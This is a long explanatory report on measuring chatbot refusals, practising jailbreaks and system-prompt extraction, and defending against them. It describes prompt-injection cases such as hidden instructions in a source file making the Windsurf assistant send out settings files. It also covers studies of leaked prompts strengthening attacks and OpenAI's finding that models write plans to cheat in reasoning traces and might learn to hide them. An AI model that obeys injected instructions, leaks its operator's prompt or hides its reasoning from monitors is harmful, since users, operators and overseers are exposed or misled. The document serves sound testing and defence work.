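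The study recommends at least three samples per prompt. That may be enough to learn what a model usually does, but it's far too few to rule out an occasional refusal. If the true refusal rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no refusals in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%. For 20 tries,

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139.$$

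A tester who sees no refusals in 20 tries therefore still can't exclude a true rate of up to about 14%.

| Tries without a refusal | Upper bound on the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

By the same calculation, a model that refuses a request all 20 times may still comply up to 14% of the time. This matters for security because an attacker can keep trying.

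Comparing two matched requests takes more samples still. With observed refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ from $n$ tries each, the approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

If the chatbot refuses the dog question 10 times in 20 and the adult question 6 times in 20, the refusal rates differ by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +50. If it refuses them 100 and 60 times in 200 tries each, the interval runs from about 11 to 29, which is good evidence of a real difference.

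Even trying one pair 200 times shows only how the chatbot responds to that pair's wording. To draw conclusions about medical questions in general, the tester needs many pairs on different medicines and animals. Trying twenty pairs ten times each would usually be more informative than trying one pair 200 times.

The timing of the test matters because the company may update the model or its filters partway through. To limit this problem, Wei and colleagues collected their data for each model within six days. A tester can also alternate the two questions so that an update affects both equally. Another check is to include a harmless control question that the chatbot should always answer. If the chatbot starts refusing the control as well, something more general has probably changed.

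### When refusals change over time

Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman that repeats the same test at regular intervals. It asks models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and always uses the same version of each page, so that later edits can't affect the result. It tests the models about every two weeks and OpenAI's filter weekly. In 2025 the researchers found these rates:

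| System | Pages refused or flagged, on average | Pages with inconsistent results between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 1.99% |
| OpenAI's filter | 2.4% | 2.95% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 0.22% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 0.10% |

DeepSeek's refusals were very stable, as one would expect if a filter applied fixed rules. GPT-4.1's refusals varied so much that the number of pages with inconsistent results was higher than the average number of pages it refused per round.

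Dai and colleagues take the drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 as confirming OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less. However, refusals citing length made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's total and only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, the rates would be nearly equal, at about 1.2% and 1.1%. The count also leaves out replies that avoid the task without saying so. GPT-5 sometimes offered a version of the text with passages removed, and DeepSeek replaced a text about Taiwan with one calling the island an "inalienable part of China".

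OpenAI didn't announce some of the changes the system detected. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the filter showed no increase. Each topic had at most ten pages, so the rise was at most four pages. The researchers don't report repeating these requests, and GPT-4.1 is inconsistent, so some of the rise could be chance.

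The researchers did follow up on a second change. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20% (two pages), and GPT-4.1's rose to 30% soon afterwards. The researchers then sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Wikipedia page | Explicit refusals in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
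| Skilled worker (control) | 0 |

In the other 12 tries with the "Abortion" page, the model avoided the task without openly refusing, so it never did what it was asked. GPT-4.1 had not refused the page on anti-abortion movements in the regular rounds. If a model refuses a prompt 75% of the time, a single check would miss the refusal one time in four.

The reruns show that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages reliably by then, so the refusals weren't a chance result from one round. They can't show how often it would have refused them in August, because nobody had taken repeated samples before the increase. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on the subject probably increased. They note that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication in the same week, but they have no evidence that this influenced OpenAI, and an unrelated update could have had the same effect.

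Cost is the main reason not to repeat every request. The researchers estimate that running the test weekly on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that repeated sampling could raise this a hundredfold. Testers could save money by testing every page once per round and, from the first round, repeating requests only for a small fixed group of pages that includes controls. They would then have a reliable baseline for those pages when the refusal rate next changed.

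## What does practising jailbreaks teach, and does knowing the internals make attacks stronger?

A tester who maps a chatbot's refusals learns where it declines, but not how well those refusals hold up against someone trying to get past them. Testing this on another company's product usually requires permission. Testers can practise legally in games built for the purpose, on models they set up themselves, and in bug bounties, where a company invites outsiders to look for flaws within agreed limits and often pays for what they find.

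### The Gandalf password game

Gandalf is an online game from Lakera, an AI security company. The player chats with a model whose system prompt contains a password and tries to make the model reveal it. Typing the right password opens the next level. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, report that more than a million people have played since May 2023, sending over 40 million prompts and guesses.

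In October and November 2024 the researchers ran a randomised version to collect data. They gave each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: open conversation, summarising text, or discussing a few set topics. The players then met these defences:

| Level | What protects the password |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | A short instruction in the system prompt |
| C1 | The short instruction and a filter that looks for certain words |
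| C2 | The short instruction and a second model call that looks for attacks |
| C3 | A longer, more detailed instruction |
| D | The word filter, the second model call and the longer instruction |

Players got the three C levels in random order. The published data contains 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players, grouped into 36,286 sessions, each covering one player's attempts at one level. Its measure of success is unusually reliable because a player either enters the right password or doesn't. In most collections of attacks, a person or another model has to judge whether each attack worked.

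Very few of the players who reached level D beat it: 2.9% in open conversation, 6.3% in summarising and 6.4% in set topics. Players on the two narrower tasks solved fewer levels on average, so the higher rates there don't show that those tasks were easier to attack. Their earlier levels were probably harder, so that only stronger players reached level D.

The researchers also sent the last prompt from each session to all three C defences. Only 14.5% failed against all three. Many had presumably just beaten a level, which would lower the figure. Still, a tester whose message fails against one kind of defence learns little about whether it would fail against another.

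An important difference between Gandalf and real testing is that each level's description hints at the defence, so players practise attacking a defence they roughly understand rather than identifying an unknown one. They also learn immediately whether they have succeeded, which testers of real products often don't.

The published results don't show whether players improve with practice. Comparing players who met a C level first with those who met the same level third wouldn't answer this. Only players who had already beaten two other C levels would have met it third, so they would probably do better even if they had learned nothing.

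### One secret, 363 models

In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) ran a similar game against far more models. Their game, Nevan, was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an attacker proves success by retrieving a planted piece of text. They tested 363 entries from OpenRouter's catalogue, using a list fixed on 6 October 2026. Every model received the same system prompt, with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it.

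The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a human researcher steering it. A program searched each reply for the exact code and removed the code from everything the agent saw, so the agent couldn't carry it from one conversation to another.

| Stage or outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Captured with techniques prepared in advance | 234 |
| Captured with techniques from the research literature | 2 |
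| Captured by the agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | 59 |
| Captured after the researcher steered the agent model by model | 1 |
| Not captured | 50 |
| Unusable, for example because the model produced only audio | 17 |

The agent captured 296 models, or 82% of the catalogue and 86% of the models that gave usable replies. These successes weren't all independent, because the catalogue lists several versions of some models, including four of GPT-4o.

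Each capture took far more attempts once the easy targets were gone. The first technique captured 116 models with one message each. While the researcher steered the agent through the last group, the agent held about 2,700 conversations and captured one model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were among the models that didn't reveal the code, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. Newer models may therefore resist better, but the pattern isn't consistent, since GPT-5 didn't reveal the code and the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did.

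The study also doesn't show which techniques work best. Each model left the queue once it was captured, so the agent tried later techniques only on models that had resisted earlier ones. Of 300 captures, including four models released after the catalogue was fixed, 119 involved French. Serpa and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean French is more effective than other languages, because the agent tried French first.

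A capture proves that the model followed a user's request over the operator's instruction at least once. It doesn't show that the model would help with a harmful request, or that it would reveal a real credential, since the prompt didn't state what the code was for. A failed capture shows only that these particular attempts failed.

### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, the tester works on a real product and has to persuade the company that a finding matters. Companies differ on which findings do. When Yang and colleagues reported leaked system prompts, Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and acknowledged them through their bounty programmes. Under its public policy, OpenAI considers model safety issues a poor fit for a bounty because they are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. Testers therefore need to read a programme's rules before they start, so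 that they know what counts as a finding and stay within what the company has authorised.

*From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, Akdag's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes an authorised test of a company's support chatbot. The attack had five stages and required no login and no software beyond a browser. It extracted the complete system prompt, infrastructure details and the internal definitions of the chatbot's tools. Akdag attributes each stage to a different design failure.

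The case is good evidence that small disclosures can add up to a detailed picture of a product, but weaker evidence that this picture makes further attacks succeed. The chain described in the abstract ends in disclosure, with no reported misuse of the tools.

### Telling three layers apart

An invented practice bot called Wicket shows how a tester can use one finding to choose the next test. Wicket greets visitors to a club. Its system prompt contains the club's password and an instruction to keep it secret. The underlying model learned in training to refuse to help people break into accounts. A separate filter blocks any message containing the word "password" and sends a fixed reply. The tester knows none of this, but can also use the underlying model directly.

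| What the tester tries | What happens | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten questions about choosing a good password, then the same ten with "login phrase" | The first ten all get the same sentence, the others get ordinary advice | Word filter | Leave the word out of all later questions |
| A plain request for the club's entry phrase, 20 times, then the same request to the underlying model, with a phrase the tester has planted and no secrecy rule | Wicket refuses every time in varying words, the underlying model always gives the phrase | System prompt | See how far the rule extends, for example whether Wicket will say when the phrase last changed |
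| A request to both for help getting into another member's email | Both refuse | Training | Compare it with a request about the tester's own email |

If the tester had started by asking for the "password", every reply would have come from the filter, and twenty refusals would have revealed nothing about the model. After the first finding, the tester should discard any earlier refusals of messages that contained the word.

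The first result doesn't show whether the filter also checks Wicket's replies, because advice about passwords would normally contain the word too. The tester can ask what people usually type after their username. If that question gets the fixed sentence, the filter probably checks replies as well.

The second comparison shows whether the system prompt is worth investigating. If the underlying model had also refused to give the planted phrase, learning the exact wording of Wicket's rule would be less useful.

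The third result is less conclusive than it looks. Training is enough to explain the refusal, but Wicket's system prompt might also forbid the same thing. The tester could discover that second barrier only after getting past the first, and might easily think the first was still blocking them.

### What the reported incidents show

In Wicket's case, knowing the layers saved the tester from wasting attempts, but it didn't reveal the password. One reported incident shows inside knowledge leading to a more serious attack, while another only appears to.

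The researcher behind the security blog Embrace The Red starts testing a new product by reading its system prompt for tools that an injected instruction could call. In the blog's *Hijacking Windsurf*, the Windsurf programming assistant's system prompt listed a tool for reading web pages, which ran without the user's approval. The researcher then showed that instructions hidden in a source code file could make the assistant use this tool to send out the contents of a settings file, where programmers often keep access keys. Windsurf's makers acknowledged the report in mid-2025 but didn't answer further questions, and the researcher published it about three months later.

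The prompt clearly helped here, because the researcher learned from it which tool to examine. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, a follow-up post, describes the same sequence with another tool. The researcher saw in the prompt that the assistant could save memories, wondered whether this needed approval, and found that it did not. The web-reading flaw later appeared in Google's programming tool Antigravity. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Antigravity inherited the flaw from Windsurf.

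However, the first Windsurf report describes a second way to steal data, through images that the assistant loads from outside servers. The researcher had found a similar flaw in GitHub Copilot the year before, so experience with another product was enough to suggest this one. An attacker might also learn about an assistant's tools just by asking, since 45% of the assistants Akamai questioned gave an informative answer about them.

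The second incident concerns EmailGPT, a browser extension that helped people write emails in Gmail. Yang and colleagues cite it, along with Windsurf, as a case in which a leaked prompt enabled a further attack. *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* (2024), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), supports a weaker claim. It states that attackers could make the service leak its system prompts "and/or execute unwanted prompts". These are two possible results of one flaw, and the entry doesn't state that the leak helped attackers do anything else.

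Synopsys, whose researcher found the flaw, listed the likely harms as loss of intellectual property, denial of service, and large bills from repeated requests to a paid model. An attacker could run up those bills without seeing the system prompt. EmailGPT's developers did not respond within 90 days.

### Can attackers do without inside knowledge?

*AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning a model shows with a refusal can help an attacker revise the request. However, nearly all its attacks on OpenAI's o3 worked at the first attempt, before there was any refusal to learn from. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. It also searched much harder for successful attacks than the original tests had, so the result can't show how much of the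 gain came from understanding each defence.

Some evidence also suggests that attackers can succeed with little knowledge of the target. The extraction agent from Zheng and colleagues relied on feedback from its own attempts, and the queries from Hui and colleagues transferred from stand-in applications to real ones. In the Nevan study, techniques prepared in advance captured 234 models without being adjusted for how each model was trained.

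However, the Nevan attacker was an agent that had built the test software from the researchers' specification, so it very likely knew what the system prompt looked like. One of its techniques relied on the code being 16 characters long. The study is good evidence that an attacker can succeed without knowing much about a particular model, but weaker evidence that one can succeed without knowing what the system prompt contains.

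### The same attacker with and without the prompt

At least one study, *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), directly compared attacks made with and without knowledge of an assistant's internal prompt. Its automated attacker plants instructions in material a programming assistant reads and revises them after each failure. The tests used simulated versions of five assistants, all running on Claude 4 Sonnet, and gave the attacker either no internal prompt, a related prompt that was already public, or the exact one. An attack succeeded if the assistant carried out a harmful command, and each figure comes from 100 tests.

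| Simulated assistant | No prompt | Related public prompt | Exact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

This is the best evidence that inside knowledge makes attacks stronger. The average gain is far too large to be due to chance, although it varied from 10 percentage points on Cline to 87 on Cursor. The related prompts worked about as well as the exact ones, so keeping the current prompt secret may achieve little once an older or similar one is public.

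The comparison may exaggerate the value of the prompt. Xie and colleagues designed their attacker to use the prompt both to write its first attack and to work out why an attack had failed. An attacker designed to work without the prompt might do better than theirs did without it. The attacker without the prompt also had only two example user requests to practise on. With the exact prompt, raising the number from two to eight increased average success from 70% to 87%. Xie and colleagues don't report the same test without the prompt, but more practice might have closed part of the gap.

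Another feature of the experiment has the opposite effect. The researchers built the simulated assistants from leaked prompts, so even the blind attacker could practise on a good copy of its target. A real attacker without the prompt would have to practise on the product itself, where the company might notice. Being able to build such a copy may be one of the main benefits of a leaked prompt.

Attacks practised on simulated assistants carried over only partly to the real products, where their success rate fell from 87% to about 50%. When the researchers kept the simulated assistants but replaced Claude with GPT-5, Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, average success fell to 26%, and on Copilot it fell from 85% to almost nothing. Knowing the prompt was not enough to keep the attacks effective when the model was different.

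Knowing only the names of the model and the user had a much smaller effect. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports a success rate of 12.7% for injections that addressed both in general terms. Using their correct names raised the rate by about 4 percentage points, while getting either name wrong lowered it to 11.1%. A tester who relies on an invented system prompt could likewise do worse than one who has no prompt.

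### Knowing the tools and knowing the rules

The internal prompts that Xie and colleagues used contained both tool definitions and safety rules, so their results can't show which mattered more. The distinction matters because knowing the tools and permissions changes what an attacker can gain, while knowing the refusal rules changes how they phrase a request.

Suppose an attacker wants something worth $v$ from the shop's chatbot, each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent. The expected gain from up to $n$ attempts is

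$$G = v\left[1-(1-p)^n\right].$$

An attacker who doesn't know that the chatbot can issue refunds may spend every attempt on a discount code worth £5. Learning about the refund tool could raise $v$ to £500. Learning how the chatbot decides when to refuse leaves $v$ unchanged but may raise $p$. If it raises $p$ from 20% to 70%, the chance of at least one success changes like this:

| Attempts allowed | $p$ = 20% | $p$ = 70% |
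|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 3 | 49% | 97% |
| 10 | 89% | over 99.9% |

With ten attempts, the attacker who doesn't know the rules does nearly as well as the one who does, so knowing them helps most when attempts are few. Someone who hides instructions in a file may have only one chance and may never learn whether it worked. A chatbot can also limit attempts by locking users out. Pfister and colleagues calculated that ending a Gandalf session after three blocked messages would have stopped 75% of the attacks that eventually got past every defence, because those players had usually triggered the defences several times first.

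Knowing about a tool isn't enough to misuse it. An attacker who knows exactly how to call the shop's refund tool may still gain nothing if the software checks every refund against the payment records. In the Windsurf case, the missing approval step mattered at least as much as the leaked description of the tool.

Some lines in a system prompt provide both kinds of knowledge. The shop's chatbot, for example, is told to discuss an order only with the person who placed it. An attacker who reads that rule learns that the chatbot can look up orders and that posing as the customer might be enough to get an order's details.

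### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would randomly give each attacker some, all or none of the list of tools, the refusal rules, and the reasoning trace after each reply. This makes eight groups, including one that gets nothing. All of them would attack the same imitation shop, with invented customers and a refund tool that moves no real money. Each attacker would have the same message limit, which would include messages spent finding out about the chatbot.

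The researchers should include both people and automated attackers, and let those who haven't seen the prompt use methods designed for attacking without it. They should also give some attackers a plausible but false prompt. If those attackers did as well as the ones with the real prompt, the benefit would have come from having some text to work with rather than from the facts in the real prompt.

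For each attacker, the researchers would record how many attempts came before the first success and how valuable the things the attacker obtained were. If knowledge of tools works as described above, the groups with the tool list should obtain more valuable things, even if they don't succeed more often per attempt. The groups with the refusal rules or the trace should succeed sooner, but their advantage should shrink as attackers make more attempts.

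About a dozen attackers in each group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Xie and colleagues found. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 385 in each group. About 770 people could test all three kinds of information at once, because each kind goes to half of them, as long as the effects don't depend much on each other.

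Gandalf attracted 20 times that many players in less than six weeks. Lakera could run a simpler version by hiding the hint about the defence from a random half of players and comparing how many in each half reach the next level.

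## What should developers hide, publish or protect by other means?

Xie and colleagues found that a leaked prompt can make attacks much more effective, so developers have good reason to keep prompts private if they can. But most applications in the large extraction study leaked at least part of theirs. Developers therefore have to decide what is worth hiding and make sure their most important protections still work after a leak.

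### Why companies keep prompts and traces private

For a small application, the system prompt can be most of the product. Yang and colleagues compare the prompt to a program's core logic and the language model to the general-purpose engine that runs it. A competitor who obtains the prompt can rent the same model and offer much the same service. This argument for hiding the prompt is weaker for the online shop, whose chatbot is useful mainly because it can look up orders and courier records.

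Secrecy also makes attacks take more work. Zheng and colleagues describe extraction as the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack. Their example is a model that answers sensitive questions in detail once the user has established an "educational context". An attacker who has read that exception can use it at once, but one who has to guess among 50 equally plausible excuses will need about 25 attempts on average, which gives the company more chances to notice the attack.

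Companies also worry about distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the replies. According to Lu and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all published reports in 2026 of attempts to copy their models through their outputs, including attempts to make models reveal their reasoning. The companies have a commercial interest in these accounts, but Lu and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the concern is justified, because a small model scored higher after training on another model's full reasoning than after training on summaries of it. This is a reason to hide traces, but hardly a reason to hide system prompts, which are of little use for copying a model.

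### Why others want them published

Hidden rules can affect people who have no way of knowing about them. For example, Meta told WhatsApp's support chatbot not to recommend contacting a regulator. ITPro quoted an open letter on the wider problem when it covered Anthropic's decision to publish Claude's system prompts. The letter argued that AI companies know a lot about their systems' limits and risks but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell civil society.

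Publishing system prompts also lets outsiders track how a company changes them. Willison (2026) used a programming assistant to turn Anthropic's archive of prompts into separate files with a version history, so he could see which lines differed between models. Attackers can read the published prompts too, and some people in the industry warned about this, but ITPro judged that publication had not significantly increased the threat.

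Security engineers have an older argument against relying on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. A key is short and much easier to replace than the design, which many people have to know.

An application's security should not depend on keeping its system prompt secret, because the application gives the prompt to the model in every conversation, the model can repeat it, and rewriting it changes the product. Attackers may not even need the text, since OWASP says they will "almost certainly" work out many of an application's rules just by using it and watching the replies.

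Kerckhoffs's principle allows a developer to keep a prompt private to slow attackers down, as long as nothing important depends on its staying private.

### How complete are the published versions?

Companies that publish prompts do not necessarily publish all of them. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that, for current models, it gives only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions. The March 2026 edition of the page had no such note, so a reader could easily have assumed that every chat used the published text.

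Patsakis and colleagues found that leaked Claude prompts were more than six times as long as the published ones. If the leaks came from chats with web search turned on, the researchers may have compared two different prompts rather than a full prompt and a shortened copy of it.

xAI has a public repository of prompts for the Grok chatbot and for Grok's account on X. When the company released them in May 2025, *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* counted xAI and Anthropic among the few major AI companies that had made their prompts public. An xAI statement that Willison quoted that July gave the reason: users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

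The repository was incomplete, though. Willison found that an instruction xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts never appeared in the repository's history. He criticised xAI for updating the files by hand and suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. In April 2026 he called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. He may have overlooked xAI's repository or stopped considering it reliable.

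Outsiders usually can't tell whether a published prompt is the one in use. A company could provide better evidence by publishing a digital fingerprint of every prompt it deploys, including private ones. An auditor who later received a private prompt could then check that nobody had altered it.

### Should reasoning traces stay hidden?

OpenAI has said it hides raw traces for competitive reasons and because they may contain material that breaks its policies. Its research on monitoring suggests a third reason. OpenAI found that models often write out plans to cheat in their traces, where a second model can flag them. This stops working if training teaches the model to hide those plans. A company that showed raw traces to customers would be under pressure to train the model to keep them polite and safe to read, and that training could make the traces useless for monitoring.

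Outside researchers lose valuable evidence when developers hide reasoning traces. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI writes that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. People outside the company often have to use the weaker method, and they can't check what OpenAI reports about its traces.

A company could address much of this by giving independent researchers access to raw traces under an agreement that bans training on them. The company would not have to make the traces presentable to the public, and the risk of copying would be small. Open-weight models such as gpt-oss already show their raw traces, but researchers can't assume that a company's models with hidden traces reason the same way.

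### Does telling the model to keep a secret work?

About 52% of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues studied already had instructions against disclosure. To measure how much such instructions help, Zheng and colleagues gave four models a known system prompt in three versions: one with no secrecy instruction, one with a simple order not to reveal the prompt, and one that described many extraction tactics and how to respond to them. They then scored how similar the extracted text was to the original, with 1 as the maximum.

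| Model | No instruction | Simple instruction | Attack-aware instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction reduced average similarity by 6.0% and the attack-aware one by 18.4%. On Claude, the extracted text was slightly closer to the original with the simple instruction than without it, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

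These percentages probably understate the protection, because a model that revealed nothing could still score well above zero by giving its usual description of itself. If that baseline score, which was not measured, were 0.45, the attack-aware instruction would have removed about half of the real leakage and the simple one about a sixth. The test also favoured the attack-aware instruction, which described the same family of tactics that the attacker used and might protect less against new ones.

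### Stronger defences and their cost

Developers can reduce leakage much further, but doing so often makes the chatbot worse at its ordinary work. Yang and colleagues tested seven existing defences on 50 realistic system prompts, using 200 extraction queries for each model and about 5,000 harmless questions. A judge model scored, from 1 to 10, how much of the prompt the replies revealed and how useful the answers to the harmless questions were. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, along with those for AREA, the researchers' new defence.

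| Defence | What it does | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | Tells the model not to reveal the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Fake Prompt | Adds a decoy prompt | 6.20 | 7.21 |
| PromptKeeper | Replaces replies that look like leaks | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt's text with learned numbers | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | Encodes the prompt as numbers inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 |
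| AREA | Strengthens the secrecy instruction | 1.40 | 7.13 |

PromptObfuscation and SysVec leak little because they replace the system prompt's text with numbers, so the model has no original text in its context to copy. The numbers only approximate the text's effect. The developer trains them on sample questions, and complicated rules that the samples don't cover can get lost.

PromptKeeper's poor result may not hold elsewhere. When Nayan and colleagues tested it on four other models, two automated attacks recovered at most 1% of prompts exactly. That test measured leakage but not usefulness, and Yang and colleagues found that PromptKeeper often wrongly flags ordinary answers as leaks in applications that handle open-ended questions.

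### How AREA works

AREA is designed to counter attention drift. Yang and colleagues found that in successful extractions, attention shifts from the secrecy instruction to the user's request. The raw relevance scores for the two differ only slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of tokens with non-negative scores was about 1.08 times as high for the request as for the secrecy instruction, and those scores were 0.096 higher on average. These averages would give each token in the request only about 1.2 times as much attention as each token in the instruction ($1.08 \times e^{0.096}$). A few tokens with unusually high scores presumably account for much of the drift.

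AREA places a soft prompt directly after the secrecy instruction. A soft prompt is a series of trainable number lists that the model processes as if they were tokens, although they needn't correspond to any words. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_t \mathcal{L}_t + \lambda_b \mathcal{L}_b + \lambda_u \mathcal{L}_u,$$

and leaves the model itself unchanged. The attention term $\mathcal{L}_t$ is essentially the average of $-\log(A_{\text{def}}/A_{\text{usr}})$, where $A_{\text{def}}$ and $A_{\text{usr}}$ are the average attention that the reply's first token gives to the tokens of the secrecy instruction and the user's message. It is zero when the two are equal and falls to about −0.69 when the instruction gets twice as much. $\mathcal{L}_b$ rewards the model for answering extraction requests with a fixed refusal. $\mathcal{L}_u$ penalises changes to its answers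 to harmless questions, and the $\lambda$ values set the balance between the three goals.

For similar protection, AREA's average usefulness scores were more than 33% higher than those of PromptObfuscation and SysVec. AREA took about nine minutes to train per system prompt on one high-end Nvidia processor, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the other two. Llama-3.1-8B's answers were still about 7% less useful with AREA than with a plain instruction to keep the prompt secret.

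A persistent attacker can weaken AREA. Yang and colleagues had an automated attacker revise its queries repeatedly, and selected those whose replies were closest to the real prompt. After 90 rounds, the replies' similarity to the prompt had reached about 0.67, although they were mostly paraphrases. A real attacker couldn't select queries this way without already having the prompt, so this is close to a worst case. When the attacker had to judge its progress from the visible replies alone, leakage rose only mildly.

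The online shop couldn't install AREA in this form, because ordinary interfaces to rented models accept text, not lists of numbers. The model's provider would have to offer it. Yang and colleagues also converted the soft prompt into ordinary text and tested that version on three agents. It reduced leakage, and the agents worked about as well as without a defence.

### Spotting repeated probing

In tests from October 2026, AdvGuard, the input filter from Nayan and colleagues, caught 91% to 100% of extraction queries mixed into ordinary traffic and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. Two automated attacks that adapt to the chatbot's replies recovered exact copies of 73% to 95% of prompts when there was no defence, but at most 1% with AdvGuard in place. The filter added an average of 33 milliseconds per query.

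The part of AdvGuard that links similar queries across a session works only after 30 related queries. Until then, the filter depends on its classifier for single messages, which caught at least 95% of extraction attempts in one set of tests but only 69% in another. Those misses matter because a single question was enough for extraction from most of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested. An attacker can also split the queries among several accounts, which AdvGuard treats as unrelated.

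False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem in practice than in these experiments, where about one query in ten was an attack. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day and ten are extraction attempts. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages would catch nine or ten attempts and flag about 100 harmless ones. So the shop might want to slow down a suspicious session or send it to a person before blocking the customer.

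Developers also can't assume that a filter for prompt injection will detect extraction. DataSentinel, an injection detector, caught only 38.3% of the extraction queries that Yang and colleagues used. Many of those queries ask the model to repeat what it has read, without any command to take over the application's task.

### Protection that still works after a leak

OWASP argues that a leaked prompt is rarely the underlying security problem. If the prompt contains a database password, the mistake was to put the password there. The travel-planning application whose mapping key leaked could have kept the key on its own server, so that the model never received it and couldn't reveal it. The model would then write only the start and destination, and the server would add the key, contact the mapping service and return the route.

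Developers can treat permissions in the same way. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose system prompt sets a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If only the model enforces the limit, an attacker may be able to talk it into allowing more. If the payment software enforces it, the bank could safely print the limit on its website. For the online shop, the software might approve a refund only if

$$\text{owner}(\text{order}) = \text{logged-in customer} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{refund} \le \text{paid} - \text{already refunded}.$$

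The software has to take the customer's identity from the login, not from the model's request, because an attacker might persuade the model that they are someone else.

Such checks establish whether an action is allowed, but not whether the customer wants it. For example, instructions hidden in a web page could make the chatbot cancel a customer's order, and the checks would allow it because customers may cancel their own orders. The application can therefore ask the customer to confirm important actions on a separate screen that the model doesn't control. Windsurf's web-reading tool had no such approval step.

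OWASP also recommends splitting work that needs different levels of access among several agents, each with only the permissions it needs. The shop could have one agent read product reviews on the web and another handle refunds. This helps only if the refund agent treats the review agent's report as untrusted, because Tenable showed that text from ChatGPT's browsing model could influence the model that had access to the user's memories.

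Some rules are too vague to put into code. Software can check the amount of a refund exactly, but it can't as easily decide whether a reply amounts to medical advice. OWASP suggests having an independent system inspect the output. That system can catch bad replies the chatbot produces, but it can also make mistakes.

The best choice between secrecy and openness therefore depends on the material:

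| Material | Reasonable default | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and other customers' data | Keep out of the context | Separate storage and access checks |
| Rules on how the chatbot treats users | Publish | None needed |
| Tool definitions | Assume that attackers know them | Permission checks and confirmation |
| Filters' detection rules | Keep private, but let auditors test them | Regular updates and limits on attempts |
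| Raw reasoning traces | Share with approved researchers | Agreements that ban training on them |

A small developer whose prompt is most of the product could reasonably keep more of it private. The case for publishing is strongest for companies whose rules affect millions of people.

### What testers may do

People who can use a chatbot don't automatically have permission to probe it. According to Lu and colleagues, major providers' terms restrict reverse engineering, automated collection of outputs, and the use of outputs to train competing models. The researchers say these terms are why they didn't extract hidden reasoning from closed commercial models, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with their test on Google's Gemini.

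A tester who breaks such terms may lose their account or face a legal claim. Whether they have also committed a crime depends on the country and on what they did. Written authorisation is the safest basis for testing and should state which products, accounts and methods it covers.

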